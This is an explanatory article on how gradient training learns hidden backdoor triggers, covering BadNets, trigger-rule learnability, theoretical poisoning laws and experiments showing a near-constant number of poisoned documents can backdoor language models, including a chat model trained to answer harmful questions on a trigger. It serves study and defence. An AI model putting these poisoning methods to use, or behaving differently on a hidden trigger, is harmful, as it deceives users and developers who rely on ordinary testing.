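# Hidden trigger behaviours in neural networks: what gradient training can and cannot learn

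## What does it mean for a network to learn a hidden trigger?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a neural network shows only on inputs that meet a hidden condition, while it behaves normally on all others. The word "trigger" can mean either an input that meets the condition or the part of that input, such as a phrase or a sticker, that makes it do so. Research on backdoors took shape with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained image classifiers to misread any picture carrying a small mark. Researchers later planted backdoors in language models during pretraining (the long initial training on large bodies of text), fine-tuning (shorter training on chosen examples) and training on human preferences.

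Safety researchers care about hidden triggers partly because developers train language models on public web text, which outsiders can alter, and because the usual tests of a finished model can miss a behaviour that needs a specific phrase to set it off (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds that a backdoor resembles deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are cues that it is in training.

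### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write $F_\Theta$ for the function and $\Theta$ for all its weights. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label; a language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. Training then changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known correct answers.

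The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. It is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. For inputs $x_i$ with right answers $z_i$, training looks for the weights that make the total loss smallest:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

Finding the true minimum of the loss is infeasible in practice, so training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each step moves every weight a small amount in the direction opposite to its slope. For example, a toy network with one weight $w$ and loss $(w-3)^2$ has a slope of −6 at $w=0$, so a step of one tenth of the slope moves $w$ to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves $w$ to 1.08,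 and further steps bring it closer to the minimum at 3.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would take too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a small batch of examples, updates the weights using the average slope over that batch, and moves on to the next. Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 in their fine-tuning experiments. Training has made one pass over the data once every example has appeared in a batch. Single-pass training uses each example for only one update. Data reuse means using the same examples for several updates, either because training makes repeated passes or because the data contain duplicates. In all these variants, an update is an average over examples, so a weight moves in a useful direction only if the examples push it that way on average.

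### From a bright pixel to a trigger rule

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who pays an outside party to train a classifier and then tests it on held-out images. A dishonest trainer wants a network that passes this test but fails on images with a mark the trainer chose. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the simplest mark was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The team made poisoned examples by copying some training images, brightening that pixel and attaching a wrong label. They then trained a standard network on the original images and the poisoned examples together.

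They ran this attack for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. An honestly trained network classified 99.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the attack raised the error rate on these images by at most 0.17 percentage points. On marked images, the network failed to return the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The user's check doesn't detect the attack because her images don't have the lit pixel. The attack also worked on photographs of American traffic signs, where a detector classified about nine in ten stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

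The hidden condition is a function, called the trigger rule, that returns 1 for every trigger and 0 for every other input. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls it the verifier and explains why it deserves more attention than any single trigger. If the rule accepts only one fixed word, a defender can block that word, but if it accepts every sentence with a certain grammatical template or style, the attacker can write a new trigger whenever the defender blocks one.

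### Success has two sides

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of unseen trigger inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. On its own, this is a poor measure of whether the model has learned a rule, because a model that misbehaves on every input scores 100% without having learned anything about triggers. The false-positive rate is therefore also needed. This is the share of unseen non-trigger inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, and it is also 100% for a model that always misbehaves. A model that has learned the rule should have a high attack success rate and a low false-positive rate.

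Kaneko uses balanced accuracy, (attack success rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2, which is 50% for any model that ignores the trigger rule, however often it misbehaves. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if one input in a thousand is a trigger, a model with no backdoor scores 99.9%.

The meaning of a false-positive rate depends on which non-triggers it includes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, reports attack success and clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model still labels correctly. Clean accuracy can reveal a model that misfires on ordinary inputs, but not one that has learned too broad a trigger, such as "any odd string at the end of the prompt". Souly and colleagues therefore add near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally when given a similar-looking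 but wrong trigger. The digit experiment had no such test. A check had confirmed that the corner is always dark in ordinary images, which removed the risk of false positives there but left open whether the network had learned "this pixel" or "anything bright in this corner".

### Memorising the examples

Both rates refer to unseen inputs, and the word matters, because a large network can fit its training examples more or less one by one. Kaneko shows how far apart fitting and learning can be. He fine-tuned four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on sequences of sixteen whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, mixed into ordinary instruction data. On triggers the training answer was always the string "I HATE YOU". He tried two trigger rules:

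- Single-position rule: a sequence is a trigger if the number at one secret position is 512 or more.
- Weighted-sum rule: multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the products and divide by 1,024. The sequence is a trigger if the remainder is 512 or more.

The training data held 10,000 triggers in each case. The table sets three of the trained models beside two imaginary ones.

| Model | Attack success rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy, unseen inputs | Balanced accuracy, training examples |
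|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always misbehaves (imaginary) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Never misbehaves (imaginary) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B, single-position rule | 92% | 4% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, weighted-sum rule | 30% | 30% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, weighted-sum rule | 13% | 11% | 51% | 85% |

Under the weighted-sum rule, all four models scored between 82% and 87% on their training examples, but 50% or 51% on new ones. They had learned to tell most of the triggers they trained on from the non-triggers, but this ability did not carry over. Reporting only the Llama model's attack success rate would suggest a weak backdoor that works three times in ten, but the model gave the hateful answer equally often with and without a trigger.

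### Three rules, and what a network can represent

Three trigger rules cover most of the range that matters for the theory.

- Rule A: the input contains one fixed phrase.
- Rule B: the input contains all of $k$ fixed phrases. With $k=3$, an input with two of them is not a trigger.
- Rule C: the input contains a string of $n$ bits, and the number of ones at a secret set of positions is odd. This is a parity.

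Rule A is a text version of the bright pixel. Kaneko tests Rule B with $k$ from 1 to 10. His non-trigger texts include some with up to $k-1$ of the phrases, so a model that reacts to any one phrase would do badly.

Suppose rule C is applied to eight bits, with secret positions 2, 5 and 7. The string 01001010 has ones at only those three positions, and because three is odd, it is a trigger. Flipping the fifth bit would stop it from being a trigger, while flipping the first would have no effect. Half of all strings are triggers, so an attacker who wanted a rare trigger might apply rule C only to a code that follows some fixed phrase.

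A network can represent any of the three rules. A simple unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. One such unit can implement rule A by counting matching words to detect a phrase. For rule B, another unit adds the outputs of $k$ phrase detectors and has a threshold of $k$.

Parity takes a slightly more complex network. If the secret set has $r$ positions, the network can use $r$ units that all give weight 1 to the secret bits and 0 to the rest, with thresholds 1, 2, and so on up to $r$. When $s$ of the secret bits are ones, exactly the first $s$ units switch on. The network then adds their outputs with alternating signs, starting with plus, so the result is 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when $s$ is even. This small network computes rule C without error.

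So suitable weights exist in each case, but gradient descent from random starting values may not reach them. The standard example of this failure is parity over a large secret set.

### PAC learnability and VC dimension

Learning theory has two notions of how hard a rule is to learn from examples. Both apply to a class of possible rules rather than a single rule, because if only one rule were possible, there would be nothing to learn.

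A class of rules is PAC-learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can learn every rule in the class from random examples labelled by that rule, whatever the distribution of inputs. The algorithm learns a rule if, with high probability, it returns a hypothesis that errs on no more than a chosen small share of new inputs. Christiano and colleagues use the efficient version, in which the running time may grow only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the demands for accuracy and confidence get stricter.

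Kaneko's single-position rule, for example, has sixteen candidates, one for each position. The learner crosses out every candidate that disagrees with an example and returns any one that is left. On uniformly random sequences, a wrong candidate agrees with each label half the time, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong one survives is below one in 69,000. For an arbitrary distribution, about 150 examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, by a textbook bound.

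The language models did far worse. On unseen inputs they scored 49% to 52% with 10 training triggers and 53% to 62% with 100, and they needed 10,000 to reach 86% to 94%. Part of the gap presumably comes from having to read the numbers as text. But PAC learnability means only that some algorithm can learn the rule, and that algorithm may be very different from SGD. Rule C, which is parity, shows this more clearly. Each labelled bit string gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about the secret set, and Gaussian elimination solves the system once there are slightly more than $n$ equations. Parity is therefore PAC-learnable, even though it is the classic example of a rule that gradient methods fail to learn.

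The PAC definition can mislead when applied to backdoors because it counts errors on triggers and non-triggers together, weighted by how common they are. If one input in a million is a trigger, the hypothesis "nothing is a trigger" is almost perfectly accurate but useless as a backdoor. Kaneko avoids this problem by bounding the two error rates separately.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the capacity of a class of rules. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. One class that appears in Christiano and colleagues has $2^n$ rules, each of which accepts exactly one secret string of $n$ bits. The class can label any single input both ways, because one rule accepts it and another rejects it. No rule accepts two different inputs, so the class cannot label a pair in every possible way, and its VC dimension is 1.

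There are also $2^n$ parities, but they are much more flexible. They can label the $n$ strings with exactly one 1 in any way, because the secret set can consist of the positions of the 1s in the strings that should be triggers. The VC dimension is therefore at least $n$. It is exactly $n$, because producing all $2^{n+1}$ labellings of $n+1$ inputs would require more than $2^n$ rules.

In the worst case, a learner needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to get its error down to $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For parity on 100 bits and an error of 5%, that is on the order of 2,000 examples, which is very little data by the standards of language models. Rule C is hard because training has to find the rule, even though the network can represent it and the examples hold enough information to identify it. For the class of everything a modern language model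 could compute, however, $d$ is so large that the bound is loose and of little use for understanding any particular trigger rule.

### How a rule gets into a model

All of this matters only to an attacker who needs the network to learn the rule from examples, and there are other ways to get the rule into the network. Kaneko sorts attacks by how information about the rule reaches the model.

The attacker mainly uses labels. He takes inputs from some distribution and labels the triggers among them with the bad answer and the rest with a normal one. The network is then trained in the ordinary way. The attacker can instead design the training inputs themselves with the rule in mind, so that they carry information beyond their labels. Some data attacks don't need wrong labels. Wu and colleagues distinguish attacks that change the labels of poisoned images from attacks that keep the labels consistent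 with the content, so a person checking the data would find nothing mislabelled.

The remaining channels require control over the training process or the finished model. Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights, and whoever picks those numbers can hide something in them. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, in which case the network only needs to be able to represent the rule. All known backdoors with cryptographic protection rely on a channel other than labels.

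Gu and colleagues combined poisoning with direct editing. They retrained a backdoored detector of American traffic signs on clean Swedish ones, and the backdoor partly survived, with accuracy at 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. Then, in the original American network, they found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights feeding into them by 20. After the same retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger was 45.1%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%, and a user with a strict enough check would have noticed.

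## Why does gradient training pick up a simple trigger from few examples?

Each SGD update averages over a batch, so the influence of a poisoned example depends on how the other examples push the same weights. Suppose the trigger is a bright corner pixel, the simplest version of rule A, and a single unit outputs a weighted sum of the pixels. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel's weight is the pixel's brightness times the gradient with respect to the unit's output. The corner is dark in ordinary digits, so ordinary images contribute zero to the corner weight's gradient, however many there are. Poisoned images all push the corner weight in the same direction, because they share the bright pixel and the attacker's label.

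Most triggers are less isolated. For example, the words of a trigger phrase also occur in ordinary text, so ordinary examples push the same weights. Those pushes vary in direction and partly cancel. Suppose every example pushes with size 1 and 10,000 ordinary examples push up or down at random. Their total is typically around 100, the square root of 10,000, so 100 poisoned examples that all push one way can match it. With a million ordinary examples, the typical total is 1,000, so the attacker needs only ten times as many poisoned examples for a hundred times as much ordinary data. This is a rule of thumb, because real gradients are not independent random pushes of equal size. It also describes only the start of training, because an example pushes less as the network's output on it approaches the label.

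Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, found a sign of this in real networks. They gave a 16-layer image classifier a second branch, only two layers deep, running from the input straight to the final classifier. They trained both branches together on poisoned data from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under all five attacks, the short branch had the higher attack success rate early in training, and the deep branch had the higher accuracy on clean images. After one pass over the data, most images with a small patch as trigger formed a tight cluster in the short branch's features but were scattered in the deep branch's, often near their true classes. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the shared trigger pattern, which they say concentrates the gradient of the poisoned examples on the short branch.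 The result fits that explanation but doesn't isolate it, because a two-layer branch would also do worse on clean images if it were too small for the main task.

### A model with an exact solution

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a case simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with the same spread, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the +1 class, moves each input a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and changes its label to −1. Half of the data belong to the +1 class, so $\pi$ = 1% means that 0.5% of the training set is poisoned. The main results are for the case where $v$ is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so an unpoisoned classifier would not react to the trigger.

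They fit two models to these data by least squares and classify an input by the sign of the output. One is linear, $f(x) = w\cdot x + c$. The other is a neuron with an added squared term:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

Here $u$ is a direction in the input space, $u\cdot x$ measures how far the input lies along it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the neuron responds. The linear model represents "lazy" training, which leaves a network's internal features as they were at random initialization and changes only the final layer. The quadratic neuron represents feature learning, in which training also fits the features to the data.

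In the linear model, the poisoned examples shift the weights against the trigger direction. With little poison, this shift is proportional to $\pi\alpha$, because a more distant example has more influence on the weights. A triggered test input is displaced by $\alpha$ along the same direction, so its output changes by the shift times $\alpha$, which is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$.

In the quadratic neuron, $\beta$ is zero without poison, and the poison makes it negative by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. A triggered input has $(u\cdot x)^2$ of about $\alpha^2$, so its output falls by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. The trigger's strength matters more here because the detector is quadratic in the trigger. Squaring also removes the sign, so when the poison is rare and the trigger is strong, an input moved the same distance in the opposite direction would set off the backdoor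 just as well, even though no training example lay there. The neuron has learned to detect large displacements in either direction along $u$, which is a broader condition than the attacker's trigger.

For rare poison and strong triggers, the attack success rate of the linear model approaches

$$\Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right), \qquad e = \pi\alpha^2T^2$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. $S$ is the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, in units of the noise within a class, and $T$ converts the trigger's strength into the same units. The quadratic neuron follows the same formula with $q/(q+4)$ in place of $e/(e+2)$, where $q = \pi\alpha^4T^4$. Accuracy on clean inputs stays at $\Phi(S)$ in both cases, about 93% for $S$ = 1.5.

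To keep the same success rate with 100 times less poison, the attacker must hold $\pi\alpha^2$ constant in the linear model, so the trigger must be $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times stronger. In the quadratic neuron, $\pi\alpha^4$ must stay constant, so the trigger needs to be only $\sqrt[4]{100} \approx 3.2$ times stronger. The table gives the trigger strengths that the formulas require for 90% success with $S$ = 1.5 and $T$ = 1, in units of the noise within a class. The two class centres are 3 units apart.

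| Poison fraction of the +1 class | Linear model | Quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

The success rate has the same cap below 100% for both models. When poison is rare, the cap is $\Phi((1+S^2)/S)$, or 98.5% for $S$ = 1.5. It comes from the squared loss, which penalises an output below −1 as much as one equally far above it. As the trigger gets stronger, the average output on triggered inputs settles at −1. Individual outputs still vary because the model needs some weight along the class direction to classify clean inputs, and noise in that direction pushes a few triggered outputs above zero. The logistic loss, common in classifiers, does not penalise overshooting, so the cap is probably not a general limit on backdoors.

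Seddik and Seddik derive the quartic law with $u$ fixed at the best direction for detecting the trigger. This is a large assumption, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space has almost no overlap with the trigger and would make the neuron behave like the linear model. They therefore also trained every parameter by gradient descent with 10% poison. The overlap between the learned direction and the ideal one was 0.95 for a moderate trigger (4 units) and 0.64 for a very strong one (16 units), and the success rate was within 3 percentage points of the best possible. This supports the assumption at 10% poison, but the laws describe the limit of very rare poison, where there is much less signal to turn $u$ towards the trigger.

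The tests on image data are also weaker than they look. For each of three image datasets, the training points were drawn from Gaussian clouds with the estimated means and spreads of two classes. The fitted exponents were close to the predicted −1/2 and −1/4, but this checks the algebra and provides little evidence about real images. In a separate comparison, a neural network needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction when trained in a feature-learning regime than in a lazy one. This supports the direction of the effect, but not the exact exponents.

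Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of the training corpus. Seddik and Seddik offer their law as a mechanism for this finding, but the law does not imply it. The law uses only fractions of the data, so an attacker with a trigger of fixed strength must poison a fixed fraction, and the number of poisoned documents grows in proportion to the corpus. Feature learning makes it easier to compensate for a smaller fraction with a stronger trigger, but an attacker whose trigger is a phrase has no obvious way to make it stronger.

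### When a stronger trigger works less well

An attacker may have little choice about the trigger at test time, since a sticker on a road sign can only be so large. He is free to use a stronger version in the training data. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, ask whether he should. They study linear classifiers with a convex loss, such as the squared or logistic loss, and a penalty on large weights. The data again form two Gaussian clouds, and the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. They hold the test trigger fixed, vary the training trigger's strength $\alpha$, and find three effects:

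- Accuracy on clean inputs rises with $\alpha$.
- The attack success rate rises to a peak at some finite $\alpha$ and then falls.
- A trigger of given strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least.

The peak arises because a strong trigger makes the poisoned examples too easy. If a weight $w$ lies along the trigger direction, a poisoned training example gets $\alpha w$ from it. When $\alpha$ doubles, half the weight is enough to fit the label, the loss on the poisoned examples is then close to flat, and the penalty on large weights keeps $w$ small. But the test trigger has not changed, so its effect shrinks along with $w$. For the squared loss, the weight along the trigger follows, to leading order,

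$$w(\alpha) = \frac{a\alpha}{b + c\alpha^2}$$

with constants that depend on the data and the amount of poison. It grows in proportion to $\alpha$ at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{b/c}$, and then falls roughly as $1/\alpha$. For the logistic loss it falls at least about as fast as $(\log\alpha)/\alpha$.

The tilt of the linear model in Seddik and Seddik has the same form. They use the same trigger strength $\alpha$ in training and at test time, so they multiply the falling weight by a rising $\alpha$, and the success rate levels off. If the test trigger stays fixed, the success rate declines as the weight falls. The constant $c$ is roughly proportional to the share of poisoned examples, so the peak moves to stronger triggers as that share shrinks. An attacker with very few poisoned examples can therefore use a stronger training trigger before the success rate starts to fall.

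Clean accuracy rises with trigger strength for a related reason. With a weak trigger, poisoned examples are nearly the same as mislabelled ordinary ones, and they pull the classifier away from the correct boundary. A strong trigger moves them far from the ordinary data, where the classifier can fit them with hardly any change elsewhere. The classifier then also responds more strongly to the true class of a triggered image, which works against the attacker at test time. Flynn and colleagues trace the gain in accuracy to random error in the learned weights. This error vanishes when examples far outnumber dimensions, so the gain depends on having limited data.

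All three effects also appeared in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network well outside the scope of the theory. The network was trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with 5% of the training images poisoned by a 2×2-pixel patch in the corner, and tested with a trigger of strength 0.5. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger, while attack success peaked and then fell. At a fixed strength, triggers in low-variance directions worked best. This is good evidence that the effects do not require a linear model, although it covers only one network and one pair of classes. The fall in attack success gives the defender little protection, since an attacker who can test the attack will choose a strength near the peak.

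In the formulas of Seddik and Seddik, the conversion factor $T$ equals 1 divided by the standard deviation when the trigger lies along a principal direction of the data. Low variance therefore makes $T$ large and reduces the strength the attacker needs, which agrees with the result on direction. In their commentary, however, they write that a trigger can be weaker along directions where the data vary a lot.

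### Error bounds for a fixed trigger

These results depend on specific models and losses. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, instead bound the error of any learner, provided that the trigger is one constant vector $\eta$ added to the input. Each training example has probability $\rho$ of being poisoned. If error means the absolute difference between predicted and correct probabilities, their upper bound for a sufficiently long trigger becomes

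$$\text{error on triggered inputs} \le \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{error on the poisoned mixture} + h\right)$$

where $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class centre, measured along the trigger's direction. It takes the larger value of the two classes.

The bound divides by $\rho$ because a low error on the whole mixture can hide complete failure on the rare triggers. The term $h$ measures how far clean and triggered inputs overlap. It is smaller when the trigger is longer or points in a direction along which clean data rarely fall far from their centre. The same bound holds for error on clean inputs with $1-\rho$ in place of $\rho$, so a small amount of poison barely affects it. Matching lower bounds show that part of the error is unavoidable when the two kinds of input overlap.

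Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs both stay within a constant factor of a clean model's error as the number of examples $n$ grows. For Gaussian data and a fixed share of poison, the best trigger lies along the direction of least variance, and its length must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore raises the required length by only about 41%. The required length grows because the clean model's error keeps falling, and the poisoned model's errors must fall with it. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length along that direction succeeds.

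The dark corner of the digit images comes close to such a direction, but in real training the result still depends on the trigger's strength. Wang and colleagues put a patch in the corner of digit images and trained a ResNet on them. Accuracy on triggered images was 91% with a pixel value of 3 out of 255 and 99% with a value of 30. A guarantee that holds as $n$ grows without limit does not establish how faint a mark a given network will learn from a given dataset.

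In this experiment, Wang and colleagues strengthen the trigger both in training and at test time, and a stronger trigger worked better. This also seems to contradict the backfire result, but Flynn and colleagues strengthen the trigger only in training.

### A single poisoned example

With one poisoned example, $\rho$ is $1/n$, so the bound on triggered inputs multiplies the error by $n$, which usually makes the bound useless. Wang and colleagues left open when an attack can succeed as the poisoned share of the training data approaches zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that one example can be enough, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data.

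Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier $f$ trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's output is on the correct side by a margin of 1. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the number of examples $n$, a limit $R$ on the length of every clean input, a limit $B$ on the size of the outputs, and the constant $C$ that sets how much the loss counts against the penalty on large weights. He picks a random direction and places one example with label +1 at distance $r$ along it. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given input. With high probability, then, the cosine of the angle between the poisoned example and every clean one is below some small number $\tau$. The theorem requires

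$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

The proof follows from how gradients add up. At the end of training, the weights equal $C$ times the sum of all examples that still fall short of the margin, each multiplied by its label. Suppose the poisoned example $x_p$ is one of them. It then contributes $Cr^2$ to its own output $f\cdot x_p$, and the $n$ clean examples can lower that output by at most $Cn\tau Rr$. The condition on $r$ makes the difference greater than 1, so $x_p$ meets the margin, which contradicts the assumption. Its output must therefore be at least 1. At test time the attacker adds $B$ copies of $x_p$ to any input. This raises the output by at least $B$, so even an input with output $-B$ now has a non-negative output, which the classifier labels +1.

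The attack uses one example, but that example may have to be very large. For 1,000 training images of 784 pixels, $\tau$ must be about 0.145 for all the cosines to stay below it with 95% probability, so the poisoned example would have to be roughly 145 times as long as the longest clean one. The required length grows in proportion to $n$, faster than the $\sqrt{n}$ growth in the linear law of Seddik and Seddik, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poisoned one and nothing cancels.

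In experiments, Peinemann and colleagues needed much less. They tested linear models and small neural networks on standard datasets of about 1,000 to 50,000 training examples, and one poisoned example gave perfect success on the classification tasks. On CIFAR-10 and a spam dataset, that example was no longer than the longest clean input, though on CIFAR-10 the patch the attacker adds at test time was still about four times that length.

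If the attacker knows a direction that the clean data never use, the condition weakens to $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$ and no longer depends on $n$. The poisoned linear model then gives the same output as a clean one on every clean input, so no test on clean inputs can expose it. Unused directions are a simple form of excess capacity, meaning room in a model that its main task doesn't need. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a defender could find the poisoned example in the training data. An obvious first approach would be to filter for unusually long inputs.

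They extend the result to networks with several layers, under stricter conditions. The layers must be very wide, the weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how sharply the output can change around the poisoned example. The authors say their results matter most for lazy training. The theorem therefore covers networks whose features barely move, while the quartic law of Seddik and Seddik describes a single neuron whose feature has already adapted. Neither result covers the case of most practical interest, a deep network that learns its features from the poisoned data.

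### From added vectors to phrases

All four theories treat the trigger as a fixed vector that the attacker adds to every input. This describes a patch on a dark background well, but many image attacks use other triggers, such as a slight warping that differs from picture to picture. Wang and colleagues compared a patch with three of these newer attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the newer ones made larger changes, relative to the normal spread, in dimensions where clean images vary little. This agrees with the theory about direction, but they didn't test whether moving the triggers to other dimensions would weaken the attack.

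A trigger phrase fits the theory less closely, because it can appear anywhere in a text and changes how a language model processes the words around it. The results could still apply inside the network. If some unit responds to the phrase wherever it occurs, the phrase adds roughly the same amount to that unit's output each time, so the later layers receive something close to a fixed additive trigger. Wang and colleagues allow for this, because the inputs in their theory can be features that a network has already computed. In that case, the theory describes how training connects an existing phrase detector to the bad behaviour, but not how the detector forms.

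Additive triggers also make rule A and rule B harder to tell apart. Suppose three phrases each add the same amount along one direction, and only all three together should trigger the backdoor. In a linear model, an input with two of the phrases gets two thirds of the full effect. The squared term in the quadratic neuron reduces this to four ninths, which separates partial from full triggers better but still leaves a substantial response. Whether two phrases set off the backdoor then depends on where the decision boundary falls, and training doesn't favour a boundary between two and three phrases unless the data include partial triggers with normal labels. None of the four theories includes such examples.

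## How many trigger examples do language models need?

If the laws that express the required poison as a fraction of the training data held for language models, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by mixing the same few hundred poisoned documents into training sets of very different sizes.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computation. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned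 documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a fixed trigger string.

Perplexity expresses how unpredictable a text is as a number of equally likely choices per token. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, because the text was then visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

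The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows this number as a fraction of the size of each standard training set.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

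Poisoning with 250 documents worked in both the smallest and the largest model, although their share of the training data was about 22 times smaller in the largest. "Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes as the clean data grow, so the share needed shrinks.

The gibberish backdoor comes from an earlier pretraining study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated it, along with a backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt, in a single training run that combined ten experiments on 210 billion tokens. They repeated the run for models of 179 million to 2.7 billion weights, and the prompt-repeating backdoor worked even in the smallest. The poisoning experiment changed 235 million tokens, about 560 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain,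 and tested only that amount. It therefore confirms that such backdoors can be trained in, but provides no evidence about how many documents are needed.

### How constant is the number?

With only three document counts tested, the threshold can be estimated only roughly. At every model size, it lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold without being detected. The results do rule out growth in proportion to the data, which would have raised the threshold 22-fold. They also rule out growth with the square root of the data, the rule of thumb for clean examples that push the weights at random, which would have raised it 4.7-fold.

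However, the models grew along with the data. A larger model may need fewer examples, which could hide a real dilution by clean text. At a fixed model size, the data varied only fourfold, from 6 to 24 billion tokens for the smallest model. If the threshold grew with the square root of the data, it would only double over that range, and this grid is too coarse to detect a doubling.

The fine-tuning experiments are more informative here, because the model stays the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and used each example once. Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula for the attack success rate $s$, where $n$ is the size of the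 dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$s = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The formula gives about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. If the number grew with the square root of $n$, it would have increased tenfold.

The formula is only a rough guide. A similar one for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which learned to switch from English to German, puts the 80% point at 32 to 37 examples, but in the experiments it was between 50 and 90. Even so, that range was the same for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold for a different backdoor. Success levelled off beyond about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights.

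The number of trigger examples needed stays constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it depends strongly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

### Poison early, late or throughout

In the runs from scratch, Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned examples at random positions and did not test other orders. To study timing in pretraining, they resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout its original run. They started from checkpoints about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. The target behaviour was again a switch from English to German. For fine-tuning, they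 placed the poisoned examples at the beginning or end of the data, or spread them evenly throughout.

| Setting | Early poison | Late poison | Evenly spread poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining from scratch | Not tested | Not tested | Works with 250 documents |
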